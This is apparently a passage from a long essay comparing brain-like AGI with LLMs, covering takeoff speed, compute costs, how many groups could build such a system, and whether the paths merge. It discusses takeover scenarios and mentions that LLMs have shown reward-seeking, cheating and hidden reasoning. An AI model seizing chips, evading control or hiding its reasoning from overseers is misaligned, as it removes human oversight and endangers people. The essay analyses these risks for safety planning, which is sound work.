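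This helps Byrnes's case, but he calls it weak evidence and says he has no experience of training LLMs. Other researchers get very different results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. Those figures include post-training. Byrnes would probably attribute much of the gain to better data, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to depend on.

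A method can improve slowly even if its core is simple, as LLMs did. If algorithms contributed as little as Byrnes thinks, LLMs owe their progress mostly to more computation and better data, which took years to accumulate. He expects brain-like AGI to avoid that delay because it would need little computation or data. If it needed a lot of computation, his account of LLMs would suggest a slower takeoff.

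If improvements to brain-like AI show up only in large systems, researchers working on small models might miss them, but a company that moved the same methods to a large cluster could see a sudden jump in capability. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past LLM improvements helped more at larger scales, and says this could be part of an argument for or against a rapid, software-driven takeoff.

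### How fast LLMs might get there

A sudden takeoff from brain-like AI counts against that route only if LLMs would advance more slowly or give more warning. Many forecasters now expect LLMs to advance very quickly too, although in 2025 it was natural to assume they would be slower.

Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, changed his mind in November after watching AI advance in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits models even better than mathematics does, because laboratories care more about whether a change works than why it works. METR, the evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

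The main dispute is whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that this self-improvement would last long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks it probably would. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, long associated with the case for a smooth takeoff, now sees a serious chance of superintelligence within a year. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until safety and security catch up.

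| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2025 | Brain-like AI takes 0–2 years to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | The first year after AI fully automates AI research brings about five years' worth of progress |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | One chance in three of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows |
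| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | More than a 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | About a 20% chance of the same, with full automation most likely around 2040 |

These forecasts cover different stretches of progress, but in several of them the last stage of an LLM takeoff lasts a few years or less. In Greenblatt's median forecast, AI goes from slightly below the best human researchers to about 6 standard deviations above them in that first year. Byrnes's two-year estimate no longer looks unusual by comparison.

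LLMs still have the advantage of giving more warning. People have used them for years, and researchers have already found reward-seeking, cheating and hidden reasoning in them while the models were too weak to do the worst damage. Byrnes's forecast leaves no comparable period for brain-like AGI, while Greenblatt's leaves one that may be short.

Fast progress in LLMs could also speed up a brain-like takeoff. Greenblatt guesses that a company with fully automated AI research could run the equivalent of a million human researchers. They could do 30,000 person-years of work, a thousand times Byrnes's upper limit, in about 11 days if experiments and computing power could keep up. The number of innovations still missing would then matter less than how long it took to test each one.

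The two routes might merge. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still says that LLMs lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove such weaknesses fairly quickly and produce AIs that learn flexibly from all kinds of experience. Byrnes would worry about such an AI as much as about one that people invented.

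### What extra time would allow

A gradual arrival would give developers more time, so they could find and fix faults in weak systems before building strong ones. Continual learning makes this harder for a brain-like AGI, because a test shows only what it can do that day. Byrnes imagines a new superintelligence that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, then spends a day reading and experimenting and comes to understand it more deeply than any human expert. Similarly, an AI that failed a hacking test could learn to hack the following week.

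More time would also let trustworthy AIs help with safety research, and Carlsmith has suggested using AI to evaluate risks and restrain dangerous development. Byrnes has little hope that brain-like AIs would help in these ways. He expects that any brain-like AI clever enough to help make AI safe would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, because by then that would take only a little more experimenting. People might also accept a bad safety plan because it sounded impressive. Greenblatt's slower takeoff would allow more of this help, as would a takeoff in which LLMs did most of the safety work first.

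The rest of society could prepare too. Christiano has proposed that safe AIs should use up the opportunities an unsafe one would need to gain power quickly, such as poorly protected computers and unexploited ways to make money. Byrnes calls these opportunities "free energy" and thinks a much smarter AI would always find more. Even if mediocre AGIs had been spreading around the world for five years, he argues, a superintelligence that arrived afterwards could still outbid or overpower them. Adding one or two intermediate generations wouldn't help, in his view, because at least one of the jumps would still be enormous. His argument is weaker if progress comes in dozens of small steps, each giving defenders time to catch up, but he doesn't think a brain-like takeoff would be that gradual.

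Developers could choose to go slowly. Byrnes thinks this would work only if one group had a large lead and excellent secrecy, and used the lead for testing. He expects this to gain months at best. A laboratory that published its methods, as Astera intends to, would have trouble keeping such a lead. Yet secrecy would prevent outsiders from assessing the risk or helping with the safety work.

Byrnes therefore wants researchers to develop safety methods and test procedures while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant. This work is not much less urgent under Greenblatt's forecast, which puts more than a year between an expensive system that automates much of AI research and a superintelligence that fits on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes has already spent several years studying human social instincts without finding a reward function he would trust.

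## How little computing it might need, and who could then build it

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about the speed of takeoff largely because they disagree about how much hardware a brain-like AGI would need. That amount also determines how many groups could build one. If training it took billions of dollars' worth of chips, only a few companies and governments could do it, and others could monitor them. If a gaming computer were enough, almost anyone who understood the method could train one.

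### The price of a human lifetime

The human brain shows that some finite amount of computing is enough for general intelligence. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate that amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

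His main method starts from the synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also scales up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex, and uses the physics of energy and information to set an upper limit. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He asks readers not to rely heavily on these numbers, because neuroscientists have no consensus.

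Those figures are for running a mind that has already learned. To estimate the cost of training one, suppose an AI needs as much experience as a 30-year-old. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP. A modern AI chip can do around 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it does useful work at 40% of that rate, the training run takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

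A thousand chips would finish in about a month. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, this would cost $2.1 million. The exact rent matters much less than the uncertainty about the brain, since the same calculation gives $21,000 at the low end of Carlsmith's main range and $210 million at the high end.

LLM developers use far more computing. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for being cheap, took 2.8 million chip-hours, four times the estimate for a human lifetime. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. Both models are from 2024, and leading developers now publish little about the size of their runs, so any figure for 2026 is a guess. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 human lifetimes' worth, mostly in 2022. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025),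 Redwood Research guessed that the largest runs would grow about 3.5-fold a year. Four years of growth from GPT-4 at that rate gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, or 3,000 lifetimes' worth. That may be too high, since Redwood also noted that by May 2025 few companies had released a model much larger than GPT-4 and kept it in service.

The $2.1 million would pay for one successful run by someone who already knew how to do it. It excludes salaries and failed experiments. Carlsmith warns that the right software may be very hard to create, and that memory or data transfer speed can limit a computer long before its arithmetic speed does. The $2.1 million is also only enough if the AI learns as efficiently as a person. If Greenblatt is right that an early version might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation, the cost would rise to about $2.1 billion.

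### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes thinks the brain does much less computing than Carlsmith's middle figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI at human speed once the method had been widely known for three years. By AGI he meant a system as good at original science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The first version might need more computing power.

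His calculation uses Carlsmith's method with lower inputs. He assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second per synapse, and one FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He thinks 0.1 is the better average. The graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

Byrnes would then cut the figure further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because engineers would need to reproduce what the brain computes but not how its cells do it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Byrnes later found a real example in the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a PC a thousand times faster, although less exact imitations had played the same games in the 1990s on PCs only about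 eight times faster than the console. The example supports the principle, but Byrnes admits he has no justification for the factor of 100.

Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge that 2022 language models had, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. From the size of those models, he estimates that this tenth holds about 10¹⁰ bits, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. The graphics card can read that much from its memory 100 times a second, which seems to him fast enough for thought.

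A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card can hold. He also accepted that a system needs spare capacity while it learns, perhaps to keep track of many hypotheses about the world until the evidence favours one. Neither correction changed his headline estimate. But the need for spare capacity makes training a system on a single card look harder than running a trained one, and how many groups could build such a system depends on what training requires.

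#### Training on ten chips

Byrnes reasons that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. For LLMs, the equivalent ratio is several hundred million, by one estimate. Byrnes doesn't have a good explanation for the difference. If the human ratio applied to brain-like AGI, anyone who could afford to run one could nearly afford to train one.

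In *Foom & Doom 1*, he therefore guesses that one gaming card would be enough even for training from scratch, though this might take many months. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and finish in a couple of weeks. At $3 an hour per chip, that run would cost about $10,000.

The two-week figure assumes less computation than Byrnes's published estimate of the brain implies. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take ten H100s six months at 40% of their top speed. To finish in two weeks, the AI would have to learn with about a thirteenth of that computation. That is possible if the brain's true rate is well below 10¹⁴, as Byrnes believes, or if an AI would waste less time while learning than children do. But the $10,000 figure then depends partly on the reduction he couldn't justify.

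#### Objections to the gaming computer

A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that the brain's activity is sparse, meaning very few synapses pass on a signal at any moment. A card running a brain-like program might therefore spend most of its time fetching numbers from memory or multiplying by zero. If it ran at 1% of the assumed speed, every cost above would rise 100-fold.

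The AI researcher Jacob Cannell accepts that knowledge is the main obstacle but thinks training would need about 1,000 graphics processors. In *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, he imagines about 1,000 agents sharing one brain-sized network. Sharing helps because a chip can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it stays busy only if many agents use each number it fetches. Cannell's estimate happens to match the thousand chips calculated from Carlsmith's figure. It is 1,000 times Byrnes's estimate, but a startup could still rent that many chips.

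Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave estimates further from Byrnes's. In early 2023 their median for human-level AI was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, at which a 30-year training run would cost about $630 million. Byrnes suspects that they had a scaled-up LLM in mind, and their definition of human-level AI was also less demanding than his.

His own biggest doubt is that researchers might miss one of the brain's tricks for saving computation and use more chips to make up for it. But the brain may use more computation than necessary for the tasks people want AI to do. Christiano observed in 2018 that a program can play superhuman chess with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Nobody knows whether science can also be done with far less computation than the human brain uses.

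### What small brain-inspired systems have shown

If brain-like methods save as much computation as Byrnes expects, some of the savings might already be visible in small systems. The best-known candidate comes from Sapient Intelligence, a Singaporean company. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 27 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading LLM. The network has two parts, modelled on how different brain regions work at different speeds. The fast part takes several steps to work out details, then the slow part updates the overall plan once, and the fast part starts again from the new plan.

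Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model solved 40.3% of the puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples, with no pretraining on text. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. The model also solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudokus, on which the LLMs scored zero.

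ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of the model produced its score. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which it calls impressive for such a small model, and 2% on a harder set. When the researchers replaced the two-speed network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the brain-inspired version had used more computation. Most of the benefit came from a simpler feature, a loop that fed the model's answer back into it for revision. A single revision added 13 points.

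The model was also far from general. It received an identification number for each puzzle and had to learn which rule went with which number, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose number hadn't appeared in its training. Its training included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from its training, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so it had learned mostly from the test's own examples.

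The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor, did better. It drops the two-speed design and has one small network revise its answer up to 16 times. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on the harder ones with only 7 million adjustable numbers. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes that the earlier model's gains may have come mainly from repetition. Engineers had already built looping transformers without needing to study the cortex, though a supporter of brain-like AI could still call repetition brain-like because the brain is full of feedback loops.

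Small models can still take a lot of computing to run. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that reuses the same few numbers many times saves memory but still has to do the arithmetic each time. On the grid puzzles, such a model also solves many rotated or recoloured copies of each puzzle and picks the most common answer. ARC Prize paid just $148.50 to train the two-speed model and run it on 100 puzzles, but the resulting model could do only those puzzles.

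#### Fruit-fly wiring

Flourish hopes to use less computing by drawing on the structure of real brains, and the closest published test of that idea used a fruit fly's brain. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the complete wiring diagram of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, as the middle of an artificial network. They left the wiring unchanged and trained only the parts that fed information in and read answers out.

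The fly network identified 98% of handwritten digits, while a similar network with random connections in the middle identified 97%. On small colour photographs they scored 58% and 52%, though ordinary image-recognition networks have long scored above 90% on the same photographs. On chess puzzles, the fly network scored about 60% after training on 10,000 games, which the researchers describe as nearly ten times better than transformers of any size. That advantage is in accuracy after very little training, not in energy or computation.

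The fly's wiring may have contributed little to the chess result. Another trained network first processed each position as a map of every possible move, capture and defence. Yu and colleagues didn't test the same set-up with random wiring in place of the fly's, so it's unclear how much the fly's wiring helped. A larger version scored 91.7% and beat a bigger transformer, but it used a conventional search that looked six moves ahead.

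*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), a later study, used the adult fly and a better comparison. It compared the fly's real wiring with many random networks with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. On tasks such as recognising shapes and judging quantities, the fly's wiring did best among the networks that used equally little wire.

A brain has to limit its wiring because wiring takes up space and uses energy. Computer chips have different constraints, so a design that is efficient in a fly could be wasteful on a graphics card, as the commenter on sparse activity feared.

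None of these systems directly tests Byrnes's estimate, because they don't plan with a model of the world, keep learning after training, or have an equivalent of the innate drives. They do show that some narrow tasks can be done by networks much smaller than LLMs. So far, when researchers have checked which part of a design produced the savings, the part taken from the brain has usually contributed little.

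### How many groups could build it

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that once the method is known, the actors able to train a superintelligence from scratch "will probably number in the tens of thousands", spread across the world. He didn't derive this figure from a count, and it depends heavily on the cost of a training run. The table compares four estimates, each at $3 per chip-hour.

| Basis of the estimate | Computation | Cost of one run | Who could pay |
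|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: ten chips for two weeks | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | $10,000 | Hobbyists and students |
| Carlsmith's middle figure, for 30 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.1 million | Startups, large university groups, rich individuals |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range, for 30 years | 10²⁶ FLOP | $210 million | Well-funded companies and many governments |
| Greenblatt: an inefficient early version | 10²⁷ FLOP | $2.1 billion | The largest AI companies and a few governments |

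Byrnes thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where every giant data centre was and what it was running, because the dangerous work could be happening elsewhere. His conclusion holds for the first two rows. A customer renting a thousand chips for a month would hardly stand out at a large cloud company, and ten chips would be almost impossible to trace. In the last two rows, governments would have a manageable number of places to watch. Flourish, with $500 million, could afford the computing in the third row but not the fourth.

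The cost of running the AI might matter even more than the cost of training it. Suppose only five companies could train a brain-like AGI, but anyone could run one on a gaming PC. Byrnes expects somebody would sooner or later steal or leak a trained copy, and others could then cheaply retrain it for their own purposes. By early 2023, Nvidia had reportedly sold about 130,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, most of them apparently to individuals.

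Low computing requirements would also make a rogue AI harder to stop. If each humanlike mind needed 10,000 advanced chips, an AI running a workforce of robots would depend on enormous data centres and on the people who supply them with electricity and spare parts. It would have a strong reason to keep those people alive. Byrnes thinks that if each mind needed one graphics card, the world would already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of minds. An AI could then survive on scattered machines and a few solar panels while its robots built more robots from scrap.

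Astera plans to publish its research, so it matters in practice how many groups could build such an AI. Forbes compares the plan with the early days of OpenAI, before competition and the need for money made that company secretive. Openness lets outsiders check the work and find its dangers. But if Astera discovered a method that ran on a thousand chips, publishing it would increase the number of capable groups from one to thousands, and nobody could reverse that. Astera has promised to weigh such harms, but to do so it would have to recognise the crucial result before publishing it. That may be difficult if the result looks like one more improvement to a small model.

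### Who gains most from a cheaper method

The usual reply is that large companies would benefit from an efficient method too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that more people can train a model of a given ability. For example, training an image-recognition program to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that everyone can get a better model for the same money.

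Suppose a new method makes every operation worth 100 old ones. A university group with 10²² FLOP can now get results that used to take 10²⁴, and a company with 10²⁷ can get results that would have taken 10²⁹, more than anyone has ever had. The university can now do what the company could do earlier, but the company has moved ahead too. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. They could then warn others and, before the abilities spread, build defences such as software that finds security holes before weaker models can exploit them.

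Research since then suggests that efficiency gains in LLMs have favoured large users even more than this. Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced came from changes that help more at larger scales. In *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, they attribute less than 10% of the total to improvements that help equally at every size. Even DeepSeek, which had limited hardware, relied most on techniques that Epoch AI says work best at scale. A small group using those techniques would get only part of the benefit.

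It is hard to know whether a brain-like method would follow this pattern. Byrnes points out that different learning algorithms improve with computation at different rates, and his forecast assumes an algorithm unlike today's. Still, the pattern is the best evidence available, and it gives some reason to expect that the companies with the largest clusters would soon have the strongest brain-like AI, even if someone else invented it.

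Large companies might not be the first to have the new method. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that everyone has access to the same methods, but they note that in practice large companies keep their best ideas secret, which widens their lead. A small group could also keep its method secret. Byrnes argues that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or university might find the new method and take it to human level on whatever hardware it had. The big companies would probably be first to use the method at full scale if Astera published every step, but Flourish might be first if it kept its work private.

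#### Whether a lead would protect anyone

Even if the largest companies stay ahead, other people are safer only if those companies can and do use their lead to protect them. Byrnes doubts that they would. He compares the problem with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world's many clever people and powerful institutions haven't managed to ban it, mostly because they aren't trying. He thinks the risk of an AI designing a pandemic depends on whether it is clever enough to do so, not on whether a cleverer one exists elsewhere.

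Pilz and colleagues partly agree. They warn that some technologies help attackers more than defenders, and that a very capable protein-predicting AI may not easily find a cure for a poison designed by a slightly weaker one. They also note that a leader's advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s. If designing a pandemic takes human-level skill and superhuman skill adds little to the damage, smaller groups could soon do nearly as much harm as the leader. For these cases they recommend that governments prepare early to restrict the spread of the ability itself. A method that ran on a few chips would make such restrictions very difficult.

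Their reply is stronger for threats that defenders can outspend. If a brain-like AI ran on one graphics card, a company with a million cards could run a million copies to look for security holes, while a hobbyist could run one to attack. This would help defend against computer attacks and might help defend against fraud and propaganda.

### Spreading power or concentrating it

Expensive AI has dangers too. If only a few companies can afford the most capable systems, those companies and the governments that control them could gain enormous power over everyone else. If AI were cheap, a small country or a hospital could run its own instead of relying on a supplier that might raise the price or cut off access. Someone who fears tyranny more than accidents could reasonably count the low cost of brain-like AI in its favour.

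Safety researchers would benefit as well. Universities can't afford to train anything near the size of the leading LLMs, so they study models that companies choose to release. If a complete training run cost $10,000, a graduate student could train a hundred small brain-like AIs with different reward functions for $1 million and see how their motives turned out. Byrnes's plans for social instincts need roughly this kind of experiment. But people with no interest in safety could also afford to train a hundred.

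AI that needs little computing might not spread power evenly, though. A company with a million chips would have a million artificial workers to a hobbyist's one. Byrnes also expects early advantages to grow. The first AI to seize some extra chips would be better at seizing more, so a world with many builders could quickly come under the control of one. He thinks requiring all AI code to be public wouldn't prevent this, partly because a small group could combine the published pieces in private. If he is right, lower computing needs would increase the number of people who might start such a takeover without making a takeover less likely.

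His argument assumes that the leading AI would be superintelligent and that no other AI would be close behind. With a slower takeoff, many groups might have AIs of similar strength and could resist one another. They could still do great damage in the process, since each would have technology that could start a pandemic.

### Language models are getting cheaper too

LLMs are getting cheaper to train, which complicates the comparison with brain-like AI. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, according to Pilz and colleagues, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

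Better algorithms are part of the reason. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes estimates of roughly three- to fourfold improvement a year, while MIRI estimated that the computing needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. If the largest LLM training runs of 2026 use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match their abilities after two to three years at MIRI's rates, or about seven years at a threefold rate. The slower rate may be more realistic for small groups, because many of the gains work best at scale.

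Most people won't need to train an LLM, because some companies let anyone download theirs, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues warn that nobody can undo such a release. A single release can put a model on thousands of computers, so dangerous abilities in LLMs could spread quickly too. But large models need expensive hardware to run well, which limits how many copies a small group can use.

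The remaining difference is who reaches a new ability first. With LLMs, a dangerous ability is likely to appear first in one of a few large companies. Governments know which companies to watch, and the companies can test for the danger and warn others, though their lead may be short and they may not use it well. A brain-like AGI that needed a thousand chips could first appear in any of thousands of places, and one that needed ten could appear in a student's bedroom, so nobody would know where to look for it.

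### When efficiency makes the outcome worse

The number of builders matters because each of them could make a fatal mistake. If each of N builders independently has a probability p of releasing an AI that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five builders each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is about 5%. With 100 builders, it is 63%. To keep the total at 10% with 20,000 builders, each would have to keep its own risk to about one in 190,000. Few industries achieve that, and some of the builders would be reckless or malicious.

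Real builders wouldn't be independent. If they all copied the same published reward function and it was unsafe, the first to use it could cause the catastrophe, and the others would add little to the risk. If the function was safe and easy to use, most builders might adopt it, and only those who deliberately changed it would be dangerous. An early builder with good intentions might also protect the world against later ones. The formula exaggerates the danger in all these cases, but it shows why even a small chance of failure per builder matters when there are many builders.

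Efficiency therefore counts against the brain-like route if three conditions all hold: a complete training run costs no more than a few million dollars, safe motives are difficult to produce or easy to remove, and defenders cannot stop an attack by a weaker AI. Carlsmith's middle figure makes the first plausible, though only for a mature method. Byrnes's unfinished work on reward functions supports the second, and pandemics are a likely example of the third.

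If researchers found a reward function that reliably produced good motives, low cost would become mostly an advantage, because safety researchers could test it cheaply and no single company would control the result. If the first brain-like AGI needed $2 billion of computation, as Greenblatt's figure implies, the companies that now build LLMs would probably still build it first. How many other groups could follow would depend on how quickly the method improved and whether those companies published it.

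## Whether the path can still be chosen, and what a push would change

The companies that build LLMs may settle this choice before anyone else can. If one of their models transforms the world within a few years, brain-like AI that needs another decade of research will come too late to be an alternative. If there is still time, extra funding for brain-like AI might change which kind of AI comes first, or it might only make the danger arrive sooner.

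### Whether language models will arrive first

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes wrote that he believed LLMs would never become superintelligent, even with pictures and sound, more RL on checkable tasks, or better software for using tools. He didn't argue for this belief. He accepted that he might be wrong, encouraged other people to plan for that, and expected the world to find out "quite soon".

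By February 2026 he had stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau". He told Liron that this was never the right term, because it implies that they stop improving at everything. Chess programs are still getting better at chess, but that doesn't suggest that one will be able to run a company. He now thinks LLMs have particular shortcomings that will never go away.

Critics say that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it already, given the money at stake. Byrnes replied in 2025 that a $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had long gone unclaimed. He thought that even billions of dollars might not have been enough. His example became a test of his view on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's models. The computer scientist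 Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*.

Byrnes's comparison still holds, but it gives his argument little support. A mathematician solved a problem that had been open for 167 years, and Byrnes thinks the brain's learning method might likewise be found after a long time. But the mathematician worked with LLMs, and Byrnes had expected LLMs to be no more than useful tools in the search for that method.

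The proof shows that LLMs can help produce mathematics that no human had managed, but not that they can build up a whole field of knowledge, which is the ability Byrnes thinks they lack. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), a post from before the proof, he compares two kinds of learning. A teenager who takes up number theory and becomes an expert years later will write notes that her younger self couldn't have read. AlphaZero made similar progress in board games within 72 hours. But mathematicians could quickly fit one of that year's LLM results into concepts they already had, which Byrnes likens to learning a stranger's name. By that standard, the Riemann proof is evidence against his view only if it contains ideas that experts need a long time to absorb. They have had it for only two weeks, so it may be too early to tell.

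The Remote Labor Index also provides evidence from ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, and people supervised the work.

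These figures make it very hard to believe that LLMs will remain a minor technology. But LLMs don't meet Byrnes's test for AGI, which is to build a billion-dollar company with no human help. Even in a freelance project, a client has already decided what to ask for. Byrnes writes that if people were like current AIs, other beings, perhaps angels, would have to keep assigning them tasks and holding the larger project together. In mathematics, people still do this for AI by setting the agenda and supplying the first strategies, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

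The need for such help could shrink quickly. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will practically never finish. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Byrnes uses a similar example to argue that RL can turn constant failure into frequent success without teaching a model any new way of thinking. But much of running a company also consists of long sequences of ordinary steps, so better reliability alone might bring LLMs much closer to passing his test.

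Some sceptics respond to each result by raising the standard. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher telling him, less than a week after the news of the proof, that AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The charge is only partly fair to Byrnes, who set his company test before the proof and hasn't changed it. But Byrnes admits that he finds it tricky to predict what LLMs will do from the limitation he believes they have. He is confident that they won't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but less confident in ruling out that they could wipe out humanity and then perish themselves. Few results in the next several years could refute such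 claims, so they aren't much help to a funder.

An LLM could also be transformative without being what Byrnes calls AGI. A model that did most of the skilled work people already know how to do might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it never founded a new science. Liron suggested to Byrnes that a model might not need original ideas to destroy the world, either.

#### When a rival might appear

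The blogger Scott Alexander offers a rule of thumb for the timing in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, which says that something that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a*. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so on this rule the next advance of that size has an even chance of arriving within nine years. In the usual form of the law, the chance of still waiting after *t* more years is:

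a / (a + t)

This falls to 75% when *t* is a third of *a*, so the advance has a one-in-four chance of arriving within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives about five years.

The rule is based only on elapsed time, and the next big advance might not be brain-like. Alexander's other argument is more useful. As long as LLMs keep improving with more computation, the largest laboratories have little reason to gamble on anything else. If LLMs stall, they will try alternatives that others have already proposed, and they will have enough hardware to quickly scale up whichever one works. A brain-like rival therefore has its best chance if LLMs stall, but in that case an LLM company might well build it.

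After the results of late 2026, LLMs look more likely than any rival to become transformative first. Byrnes could still be right that a different kind of AI will follow and go much further.

### Whether the paths are separate

LLM developers are already relying less on imitation, because pretraining brings diminishing returns. A commenter on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* estimates that the error training could still remove scales as roughly C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation, so ten times more computation removes only about 11% of it. A model learns far less per hour of computation from RL than from pretraining, but it learns skills that companies want. Byrnes has seen a guess that RL takes 20% of training computation, and allows that the true share could be over half. Even at half, he thinks RL might supply only 0.01% of the information a model learns,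 though a small amount of information can change a model's behavior a lot.

This shift could change the networks. Transformers suit pretraining because they can process a long passage of text all at once, but the same design limits how long they can think without writing anything down. Another commenter argues that as pretraining becomes a smaller part of the cost, developers have less reason to keep that design. They might turn to networks that hold a train of thought in internal loops, as the brain does. A 40-page survey of this "latent reasoning", with 30 authors, appeared in 2025. A third commenter expects developers to be under growing pressure to adopt it by 2032 at the latest. Byrnes took no position on this. If developers did adopt it, overseers would lose much of the written reasoning they now read from LLMs, even if no one had set out to copy the brain.

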